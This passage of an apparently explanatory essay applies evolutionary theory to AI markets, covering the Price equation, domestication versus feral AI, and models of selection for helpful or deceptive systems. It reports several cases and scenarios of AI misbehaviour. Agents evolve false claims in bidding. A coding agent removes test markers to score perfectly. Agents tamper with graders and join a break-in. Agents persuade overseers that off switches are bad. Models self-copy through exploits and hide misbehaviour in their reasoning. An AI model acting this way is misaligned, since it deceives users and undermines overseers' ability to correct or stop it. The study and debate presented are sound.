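The lack of a penalty for errors explains why accuracy didn't have to rise in the token market, but not why it fell. It fell because token use and accuracy are correlated traits, so selecting for fewer tokens also lowered accuracy. A language model that writes out its working can use each step in the next, as a person does with scratch paper, but an agent told to stay silent has to produce a ten-digit result almost in one go.

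Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token count was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so the link comes from how the model works rather than from the markets.

The Price equation shows how selection can move a trait that has no price. Suppose that relative fitness depends only on the number of tokens, t, so that w = c + bt, where c is a constant and b is negative because tokens cost money. Then

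Cov(w, accuracy) = b × Cov(t, accuracy)

Since b is negative and the covariance of tokens with accuracy is positive, selection lowers accuracy. It would not change accuracy only if tokens and accuracy were uncorrelated. The real market had a bankruptcy threshold and wasn't exactly linear, but the direction of the effect is the same.

A buyer who knew about the link could pay for accuracy as well. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose a well-known link, and they expect others to be harder to foresee. They note, for example, that training a model to write insecure code can also make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. If a market rewards one trait and nobody measures another that goes with it, the damage may go unrecorded. The researchers compare the cheap, useless agents with the selfish AI systems that AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has warned about, but the agents in their study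 were not pursuing interests of their own.

The experiment's most important difference from an actual market is that it has no real buyers. Customers who checked the sums would soon stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the token market resembles one in which customers can't or don't check the answers. Most deployed AI systems face some pressure to save tokens, and Pilgrim and colleagues think poor performers are less likely to succeed where people verify the work.

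The researchers present the study as a demonstration and list other limits. The study used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or communicate. The two markets differed in two ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much either payment rule contributed by itself. They haven't yet tested a market that prices both accuracy and tokens.

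### Agents that know the rules

The agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment could reason about how to win. In each run, 12 of them played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone does better if everyone gives, but each agent can keep its own resources and still receive from others. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated another agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

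Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those on GPT-4o became less generous, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. All three faced the same rule for survival, so that rule alone doesn't determine what evolves. Starting conditions seemed to matter too. Cooperation grew in three of Claude's five runs, where the first generation had given away at least 50 per cent on average, and failed in the two where it had given 44 and 47 per cent.

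It isn't clear how much of this was due to selection. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, which suggests that the rewriting itself increased generosity. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and they had no neutral condition to measure it.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents running on six leading models bid for contracts, and a client chose between them based on what they said about themselves. After one session, each agent reflected on it and revised its strategy by rewriting its own instructions. When agents were given no instruction about honesty, their win rates rose from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent, and the share of sessions in which an agent made at least one false claim rose from 84–94 per cent to 90–98 per cent.

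Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception, which is too strong, since most agents were already making false claims before they revised anything. They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative can't displace it. Testing that would have required honest and dishonest agents to compete for shares of a population over many generations. Their agents made a single revision and left no copies, so in the Price equation's terms, the whole change was transmission.

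## How market selection differs from biological selection

Field mice and chatbots can both meet Lewontin's three conditions, but people design the next generation of chatbots. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that a process can be more or less Darwinian, depending on how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection. He imagined a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes tend to have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck.

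Some living things are far from the textbook case of biological selection. Slime moulds, for example, have no clear divide between generations. Outside biology, empires grow and shrink without having offspring, and most computer viruses multiply without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that competing AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it.

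| Feature | Typical in biology | AI markets, with an example | Exception in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutations and the shuffling of parents' genes | Deliberate changes, such as a new reward signal | Plants whose genes people have edited |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Anything from a reworded prompt to a new kind of model | Duplication of a whole chromosome |
| Transmission | Vertical, from parent to offspring | Also horizontal, as when a company copies a rival's feature | Gene transfer between bacteria |
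| Acquired traits | Rarely inherited | Often inherited, as when Composer keeps what it learned from programmers | Bacteria that inherit immunity to a virus |
| Population size | Often millions | A few leading assistants, but over 1.8 million models on one sharing site | A few birds that colonise an island |
| Generation time | Typical of the species | From five hours for Composer to months for ChatGPT's models | Seeds that lie dormant for decades |
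| What is copied | DNA | Weights, prompts, training recipes and features | Songs that young birds learn from adults |
| Control of reproduction | No planner | People, as when OpenAI retired GPT-4o | Livestock and crops |

AI systems also differ in how Darwinian their development is. The simulated market for arithmetic was fairly Darwinian, since software replaced bankrupt agents with rewritten copies of successful ones. The process is much less Darwinian when a company spends a year planning a single new model. The Price equation applies to both, but more of the change in the company's case comes from transmission.

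### Variation by design

In cells with a nucleus, copying DNA generally introduces at most one mutation for every ten billion base pairs. A computer can copy a model's weights without errors, so AI systems would hardly vary if nobody changed them. Developers rely mainly on directed variation, meaning new variants they design to succeed.

Developers don't always get the results they had in mind, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Boudry and Friederich think it matters more whether selection is deliberate than whether variation is. Some plant breeders, for instance, use radiation to cause random mutations in crops, but their preferences still determine what the crop becomes because they choose which plants to keep.

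Family trees of AI models show signs of directed change. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were fine-tunes, made by training an existing model further. The study treated each model's labels, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA.

Laufer and colleagues found that a model's labels usually resemble its sibling's more than its parent's. If labels changed at random, the reverse would be true, because one round of changes separates a model from its parent and two separate it from its sibling. Suppose a parent supports eight languages and has a restrictive licence, and two developers each make an English-only version with a permissive licence. The two new models match each other on both points but differ from the parent on both.

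Across the site, licence labels tended to change from restrictive to more open, sometimes in conflict with the parent model's terms, and language labels tended to change from many languages to English alone. Documentation became shorter and more often came from templates. The researchers suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market or from developers' habits. But labels are only indirect evidence of how a model behaves, and sibling models could look alike because the same software filled in their labels.

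### Large steps and lucky founders

Biological evolution usually proceeds by small genetic changes, though a single mutation can occasionally give an animal an extra limb. Engineers can make large changes on purpose because they have some idea of what will work.

In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same Hugging Face records to study how models gained the ability to handle images as well as text. Only 50 of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, or about 0.2 per cent, were vision-language models, whereas gradual change would have produced many. Of the vision-language models made by fine-tuning, 94.5 per cent had a parent that could already handle images. About 60 per cent of all vision-language models had no recorded parent.

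The ability therefore seems to have entered model families mostly through rare, large steps, and fine-tunes then inherited it. The steps were probably smaller than they appear in the records, because many vision-language models combine an existing text model with a component that processes images, and their developers may not list the text model as a parent.

A few early models had a very large influence. Donut was the parent in 28 per cent of the recorded fine-tuning links between vision-language models, and the top three models accounted for 49 per cent. Biologists call it a founder effect when a few individuals start a new population and their descendants inherit whatever traits the founders happened to have. If the model that most developers build on flatters people, many of its descendants may do so too, even if nobody chose them for it.

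Chance also matters more in a small population. The three equally popular assistants in the Price equation example flatter in 10, 30 and 50 per cent of their answers. If a lawsuit unrelated to flattery shut down the third and its users split evenly between the other two, average flattery would fall from 30 to 20 per cent. This fall would count as selection in the Price equation, even though it happened by chance.

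### Copying between rivals

A company can copy a feature from a rival, but a mouse can't pick up a useful gene from another mouse. Copying a trait from a contemporary, rather than inheriting it from a parent, is called horizontal transmission. Developers of open models can also merge the weights of two or more models, producing a model with several parents. Bacteria frequently exchange genes too, including genes for antibiotic resistance, and biologists have found gene transfer in plants and animals, sometimes across species.

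Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages become tangled in this way. One reason is that a trait can spread without the product that first had it. Suppose an assistant wins customers because it remembers past conversations, and also happens to flatter them. If rivals can't copy its memory, customers will keep switching to it, and flattery will spread along with memory. But if rivals add their own memory feature within a month, memory will spread and flattery may not. To copy memory without flattery, though, rivals have to know which of the two customers wanted.

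Inheriting acquired traits also speeds up adaptation. A new version of Composer can keep what earlier versions learned from programmers, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work. Some bacteria do pass on an acquired trait, though. They store pieces of a virus's DNA after an attack, which makes their descendants immune to it.

When a company releases new versions quickly, customers can't judge each one. If Cursor released a version of Composer every five hours, a customer who renewed after a month could have used more than 100 versions. Her renewal would reward Cursor's way of training models, but it couldn't favour any particular version. Selection among the versions would depend on faster signals, such as whether programmers kept the model's edits.

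People also decide which models get successors. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. They compare this control to domestication, in which people choose which variants reproduce.

### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly a population adapts by selection, by inherited learning, and by a search that its members control. Their model can describe a plant whose seeds sprout either early or late. Each year suits one kind of seed, and it is the same kind for every plant. A seed that sprouts at the right time leaves m offspring, and one that sprouts at the wrong time leaves none. If early sprouting succeeds with probability p, and a fraction f of a plant's seeds sprout early, the average logarithm of its lineage's growth is

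log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

A lineage grows fastest over time when the fraction of its seeds that sprout early (f) equals the fraction of years in which early sprouting succeeds (p). If early sprouting succeeds in 80 per cent of years, for example, the best fraction is 80 per cent. If all the seeds sprouted early, the first bad year would wipe out the lineage.

Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by behaving in any other way:

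growth regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the better action succeeds 80 per cent of the time but the lineage chooses it only 50 per cent of the time, the loss per generation in natural logarithms is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19

Such a lineage's growth factor per generation is typically about 82 per cent of the best lineage's. If both start at the same size, it will typically be about 15 per cent as large as the best one after ten generations.

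Now suppose early sprouting used to succeed half the time and suddenly starts to succeed 80 per cent of the time. A few plants already behave in the new best way, while the rest still split their seeds evenly. Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which the population could adapt:

- **Darwinian:** no lineage changes its behaviour, but the well-adapted one gradually takes over.
- **Lamarckian:** the other plants also learn. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and passes on the improvement. The name comes from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.
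- **Agent-directed:** each generation first produces several variants of itself. An outside evaluator picks the best, which then learns as before.

When customers switch between unchanging chatbots, the market adapts in a Darwinian way. When a company trains each version on reactions to the previous one, the process is closer to Lamarckian adaptation. Unlike plants, AI systems are also capable of agent-directed adaptation, which resembles a coding agent rewriting its own program in several ways and keeping the version that does best on a test.

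Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution is fastest in the long run, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. In the example, Δ is 0.19, so learning has to close more than about 17.5 per cent of the gap in each generation. The worse the old behaviour is, the faster the well-adapted lineage takes over, and the faster learning must be to beat it.

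The simulations used a smaller change, from 40 to 60 per cent, with one individual in 10,000 already adapted and λ set at 0.10. Removing 99 per cent of the growth regret took 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with selection and learning, and 6.2 when each generation also tried one variant. Trying ten variants reduced this only to 3.9 generations, because no variant could close more than half the gap.

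With slow learning (λ = 0.01), learning took 223 generations, longer than selection alone. Slow learners improved just enough to avoid losing out to the well-adapted lineage, but not enough to catch up quickly. A company that keeps patching a poor product might similarly delay a better rival's success.

The ranking partly follows from the assumptions. Every variant in the model moves towards the best behaviour, whereas real changes to AI systems can make them worse. The Darwinian version has no mutation, so it depends entirely on a few individuals that were well adapted from the start. The comparison also counts generations, although testing more variants may cost more and take longer. When Lo and Zhao include that cost, trying fewer variants can be better on harder problems, because each attempt achieves less.

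### More search for the wrong thing

So far, the evaluator's target has been the best behaviour. Suppose instead that the target is to sprout early 30 per cent of the time, when 80 per cent would be best. The population starts at 50 per cent, with a growth regret of 0.19. If search and learning close half the gap to the target in one generation, the population moves to 40 per cent and growth regret rises to 0.33. If more search closes nine-tenths of the gap, the population moves to 32 per cent and growth regret rises to 0.49. Measured against the evaluator's target, the second case would show more progress.

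An imperfect target can still be useful. If the evaluator favoured 70 per cent, growth regret would fall from 0.19 to about 0.03. More search would achieve that improvement sooner but could not remove the remaining error.

Selection can still correct the error because it depends on which plants leave offspring, whatever the evaluator prefers. But small errors last longer than large ones. If one plant in 10,000 had the best behaviour and the rest had settled on 30 per cent, its descendants would typically make up half the population after about 17 generations. If the rest had settled on 70 per cent, it would take about 360 generations.

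Lo and Zhao give a real example of faulty evaluation from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

Search is less risky when the evaluator is more reliable. Proof-checking software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but nobody has an equally exact way to check whether a chatbot gave good advice about a marriage. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working at once had produced a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents took about 88 hours to reach it and another 17 to formalize it and check it with such software. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

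### Programs that design their successors

Harris models a future in which AI systems design their own successors, and people control only how much computing power each gets. The possible programs form an infinite tree, with branches from each program to the successors it might design. Each branch has a fixed probability. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people allocate to its descendants. Programs can't return to an earlier design, whereas a mutation in DNA can reverse an earlier one.

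Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because people can choose only among the programs that exist. If each program designs a single successor that is worse than itself, average fitness falls in every generation and may approach zero. Biology has a milder version of this problem. A very fit organism whose mutated offspring mostly do badly can lose out to a less fit one with hardier offspring. Experiments with viruses have supported this prediction.

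A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, the first has twice as many descendants as the second. After three, the second is ahead by 3.375 to 3, and its lead keeps growing.

Harris adds a locking condition, under which every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. The copy has the same fitness and produces only more copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the programs' average fitness then approaches the highest reachable level, because a bad successor can no longer undo earlier progress and the fittest copies outgrow the others.

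A weaker condition requires only that each program have a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. That successor may then produce mostly poor programs, so progress can still be lost. Harris can guarantee only that long-run average fitness will be at least η times the best possible level, which is a tenth of that level if η is 0.1.

Even with locking, high average fitness may not be enough. Nearly all programs end up close to the maximum, but if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the few exceptions would matter more than the average. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep making up a large share of the population.

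Harris divides fitness into a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. He assumes fitness is the sum of the two parts and that successors inherit them independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, selection then drives both to their maximum. For example, if capability contributes 2 and deception adds 0.5, an honest program has a fitness of 2 and an equally capable but deceptive one has 2.5. If they start with equal shares and pass on their traits unchanged, the deceptive line will be about nine times as large as the honest one after ten generations.

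This result depends on deception adding to a program's fitness. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, or if evaluators usually caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, the fittest program could be an honest one.

Harris suggests that objective tests might reduce selection for programs that deceive people, since flattering a human judge would no longer help. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests, as the agent that removed the markers did.

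### How well the models fit today's markets

People have much more control over AI today than they do in Harris's model. Engineers choose the training data, set the rewards and reject successors they don't like. If new models kept getting worse, a company could go back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Fitness is therefore unlikely to fall steadily for now, though that would become more plausible if developers left more of the design to AI systems.

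Companies partly meet the locking condition in Harris's model by keeping the weights of old AI models. But a locked copy there keeps the same fitness forever, while a real AI model can lose its users when better ones appear. Harris's tree also leaves out merging, although Cebrian's data include 11,594 recorded merge links from text models alone.

Several groups together determine how computing power is allocated. Investors fund companies, managers divide up the budget, and customers provide revenue. A manager may fund a weak prototype because it looks promising, or cancel a popular model because it costs too much to run. Deception could therefore help a model at several points, for example by persuading users to keep subscribing or by getting the model past a safety test. But with several groups involved, more people also have a chance to notice the deception.

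In Lo and Zhao's model, selection corrects the evaluator because the two are independent. The model is therefore too optimistic about correction if all of a market's signals share the same error. With chatbots, users' approval can influence training, testing and subscription renewals, so all three may favour a harmful answer that users like. Correction then has to come from something else, such as an unexpected repair bill for a food truck owner.

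Their environment also changes once and then stays the same, whatever the population does. AI systems, however, can change the people whose choices determine which systems succeed. If flattering chatbots taught users to expect flattery, the most successful behaviour would move closer to what those chatbots already did, and the chatbots' growth regret would fall even though their answers had not improved.

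## Whether competition will favour selfish or obliging AI

Flattering chatbots do well because people decide which AI systems survive, and people often like flattery. Some researchers expect that in the long run competition will instead favour AI that spreads at people's expense.

### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. His argument runs roughly as follows:

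1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection can act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries pushes people to give AI agents more decisions and less supervision, because anyone who holds back falls behind.
3. Agents with weak constraints outperform agents with strict ones, so they spread.
4. As AI systems take over the design of their successors, developers' intentions matter less and selection matters more.
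5. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness, and the conditions that make some animals altruistic are unlikely to make AI altruistic towards people.

If this is right, a careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because its altruistic agents would lose out to less altruistic ones built by others.

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story he calls speculative. A company's AI has produced successful advertisements for a year, so the managers stop checking its work. Later they let it plan whole campaigns, and give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Meanwhile, less responsible companies replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and can also profit from breaking the law. Some agents persuade their overseers that an off switch makes them less reliable, and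 others become so entangled in power grids or people's private lives that nobody dares to switch them off. Agents that happen to behave in these ways stay in use for longer and companies copy them more, so the behaviours spread without any engineer having to design them.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept the first premise but deny that selfishness follows. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. Under domestication, people select for traits that suit them. If a breeder keeps only the calmest ten of every hundred puppies, competition is intense, but it favours calm dogs. In an essay on the website Human Progress, Boudry adds that most breeds are friendly because people put down dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them breeding.

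Companies want AI that customers will buy and regulators will tolerate, so Boudry and Friederich expect even ruthless competition to favour traits like obedience. They compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, which also sell risky technology. The comparison works best where failures are conspicuous, as plane crashes are, and less well where a customer may never find out that an assistant gave her bad advice.

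Part of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish". A mother who feeds her child is selfish in an evolutionary sense, because the behaviour spreads her genes, but she does it out of concern for the child. An assistant that spreads because it helps people is selfish in the same sense, but it needn't be indifferent to them. Selection always favours traits that get copied. Showing that these traits will involve disregard for humans requires a further argument, which is hard to make under domestication.

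Any advantage from weak constraints also depends on how likely rule-breaking is to be caught. Suppose an agent can break a rule to earn its company an extra £10,000, but the company loses that gain and pays £200,000 if a regulator finds out. Breaking the rule pays on average only if the chance of getting caught is below about 5 per cent. Hendrycks's agents break the law only when it pays, so they would still beat an agent that never broke it, but their advantage shrinks as detection improves. It could disappear if customers avoided agents with a reputation for breaking rules.

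The domestication reply is weakest where AI systems design their successors. Evolution directed in this way may be less Darwinian, but it isn't necessarily domestication, because an AI system could design its successor with great foresight and still use criteria that don't suit people. In Harris's model, for instance, deceiving people can raise a program's fitness.

Boudry and Friederich also leave aside the argument from instrumental convergence. According to this argument, staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might do both even if selection had not favoured these behaviours. Boudry and Friederich could therefore be right in their reply to Hendrycks without having shown that advanced AI would be safe.

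### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. An early example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems have produced parasites, and parasites of parasites, without anybody selecting for them.

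The two scenarios closely match Boudry and Friederich's domestication and "going feral". Both sides think AI reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how safe breeding is and how close AI has come to escaping it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them. Breeding a cow to give more milk, for example, doesn't make it better at opening gates. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, and the three researchers worry that this will make it better at deceiving people and escaping control, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry answers that chess programs far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control than they were decades ago. This is a good reason to doubt that ability alone produces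 a drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a coding agent can run commands on a computer, so an equally large gain in the agent's ability could matter much more for control.

The biologists and Steels also object that the domestication argument presumes central control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can copy and change them. A company may select for docility, but a platform that later adapts the model may select for engagement, and a criminal may select for skill at evading filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, since medieval crops and dogs also came from thousands of people with different tastes. He thinks such variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. His argument holds only where tastes differ, and many selectors can share a taste for flattery. It also takes only one selector to release an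 agent that copies itself.

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong. People evaluate a complex AI system by its behaviour, without fully understanding what produces it, so they may miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one of every ten million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of catching this, but with a billion daily conversations it would happen about a hundred times a day. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders didn't understand genetics either. But one bad dog can bite only a few people, so breeders never had to rule out such rare events.

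The reply also cites reports that AI systems have copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. These reports are the most concrete evidence they offer that the danger is near. To evolve, though, such copies would also have to obtain computing power for long enough to multiply, and pass on differences that affected how well they spread.

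Developers who train a chatbot on users' reactions reward successful deception, because a falsehood that earns approval can become more common in the next version. This happened with false booking confirmations in an experiment by Williams and colleagues. Boudry thinks that talk of AI deception misuses the word. A moth whose wings mimic another species doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but its genes spread if the mimicry works. He says a language model has no such stake, because nothing about its future propagation depends on whether it deceives anyone. That claim is too strong for chatbots trained on users' reactions, although this feedback is much weaker than the selection that shaped the moth and doesn't give the chatbot a lasting interest in its own survival.

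The two sides disagree less about policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't make much use of the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for when a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls.

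### If AI went feral

An imperfect attempt to remove self-copying AI could make the problem harder to solve, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and 1,000 of them happen to hide well. A clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones. The hidden copies' share of the total then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

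| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one clean-up | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| After two | 100 | 250 | 71% |

The first clean-up removes 99 per cent of the population, and the second removes about 97 per cent of what remains. A third would remove only about 64 per cent of the rest. If the survivors then multiplied, the new population would consist mostly of copies that hide well. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that human control over reproduction has to be absolute, which would be very difficult with models whose weights are already public.

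They also point out that feral AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to do damage. The rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence, and a program that merely copied itself efficiently would use up computing power and electricity that people need.

Boudry expects an arms race with no final winner. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and some change their own code, but defenders have kept adapting. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes an exception, that our own ancestors drove many large animals to extinction, but answers that those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI to hunt down the feral kind. That depends on the domesticated AI staying loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral AI.

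### Harm without selfishness

Ramsey and Tao argue that the danger does not lie in selfishness. One reason to take this seriously is that an AI system can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal, such as a good grade on a test, that has nothing to do with surviving or being copied. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents to measure their abilities. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

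Harm can also come from a trait that people like. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues, as Boudry and Friederich do, that nothing in the development of AI selects for domination. It predicts that AI will become submissive and sycophantic because people select AI for being useful. The danger, it argues, is that chatbots will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and make them more extreme.

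In a middle case between wild evolution and successful domestication, people get the traits they select for, but those traits harm them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high. Boudry finds the question misleading because, he says, the plants didn't manipulate anyone. He argues that if a company breeds AI to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes.

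He is right that calling the plant selfish explains nothing, but blaming bad intentions doesn't explain every case either. OpenAI didn't intend its GPT-4o update of April 2025 to flatter users, and the users who pressed thumbs up weren't trying to harm themselves; both responded to what looked good at the time.

A breeder can also avoid this trap more easily when the harm visibly falls on someone else who will complain, such as a neighbour bitten by a dog. When a chatbot agrees with its user that his sister is entirely to blame for their quarrel, the sister has the most reason to object, but she isn't part of the conversation. The user may rate the answer highly and never learn how it harmed him.

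### When helping people pays

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. Lo and Zhao built a model to find out when this would be true. In the model, "aligned" copies of an AI system use part of their resources to serve humans, while "self-directed" copies use all of theirs to make more copies of themselves. All the copies of one system form a lineage, and lineages compete.

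Even if AI systems depend on people, competition favours helpful ones only if people reward the particular lineages that help them. If one lineage makes people richer, and people then build data centres that every lineage can use, its rivals benefit without having helped.

Lo and Zhao argue that helping can work like insurance. Copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all at once. If people then restore the copies that have helped them, a lineage with some helpful copies will recover.

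A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal generation, each self-directed copy becomes 2 copies and each helpful one becomes 1.5. In one generation out of ten, on average, a fault stops every copy. People restart each helpful copy, which leaves 1, and they abandon the rest. If a fraction f of the lineage is helpful, the average logarithm of its growth is

0.9 × log(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × log f

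A lineage's typical growth rate is highest when f, the fraction of its copies that are helpful, is 0.4. A lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest until the first fault wipes it out. One with only helpful copies survives every fault, but typically grows by 44 per cent a generation, compared with 55 per cent when f is 0.4. Selection therefore favours a mixture, even though none of the systems plans ahead or cares about people.

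The next table changes what happens after a fault.

| After a fault | Helpful share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| People restart all helpful copies and no others | 40% |
| People also restart 20% of self-directed copies by mistake | 17.5% |
| People also restart 31% of self-directed copies by mistake | 0% |
| 10% of all copies restart themselves, and people restart the remaining helpful ones | 30% |
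| 10% restart themselves, and people can restart half of the remaining helpful ones | 20% |
| 10% restart themselves, and people can restart a quarter of the remaining helpful ones | 0% |

Mistakes by humans weaken the insurance because a self-directed copy may recover without having helped people. Autonomy also weakens it, since a copy that can restart itself needs rescue less. The last two rows show dilution, where the AI population has outgrown people's capacity to restore it. Dilution matters here only because some copies can restart themselves. Without that ability, a lineage with no helpful copies would still die at the first fault, so the favoured share would stay at 40 per cent however few copies people could save.

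People may also stop choosing AI systems carefully, because working out which ones have been helpful takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from that work, each person is better off leaving it to others. Lo and Zhao find that even when those who do the work get some extra benefit, the practice survives only if enough people already take part. Once participation falls too far, AI becomes less helpful, which makes the effort even less worthwhile.

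Selection that favours some helpfulness may still not favour enough for humans to survive. In the model, helpful copies make the human population grow, self-directed ones make it shrink, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI can grow without human help, a shrinking human population can restore fewer copies, so lineages gain less by helping, and the human decline can speed up. If AI can't restore itself, it declines along with the people it depends on, which limits the harm.

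Strict control doesn't remove the difficulty. Lo and Zhao show that when people sometimes misjudge AI systems, penalties must be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour, but not so strong that the systems do better by only appearing helpful or by escaping control. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Even if restrictions produce helpful AI, the helpfulness gradually disappears if people stop rewarding it once the restrictions end.

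The model's assumption that helping people leaves an AI fewer resources for copying itself fits a possible future better than the present. Today's assistants spread largely because they help, and one that devoted its resources to copying itself would quickly lose its customers. The model is most relevant to AI that can earn or seize its own computing power. It doesn't estimate how soon such AI might exist, or how accurately real people would reward helpful systems.

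A more distant possibility is that humans and AI could stop being separate competitors. Rainey and Hochberg proposed in 2025 that the two could become parts of a single evolutionary individual, much as ancient microbes merged to form the complex cell. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out three routes. Lasting AI systems that don't reproduce could change how selection acts on human groups, AI lineages that do reproduce could form partnerships with people, or each generation could inherit AI as part of how children develop. Only the last two could create a human-AI combination that reproduces and evolves as a unit. Shared reproduction would give both parts a common interest, but Rainey also discusses transmissible cancers, which arose from animals' own cells and became parasites.

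### What developers did in 2026

Hendrycks's claim that competition makes developers less cautious is easier to test than his predictions about distant AI, because developers have already had to decide how cautious to be under competition.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Hendrycks predicted. A developer relaxed a strict rule because its rivals had not bound themselves to one. But the rule constrained the company's pace, not the behaviour of its models. A developer in a hurry can still select for obliging models, though it will have less time to check them.

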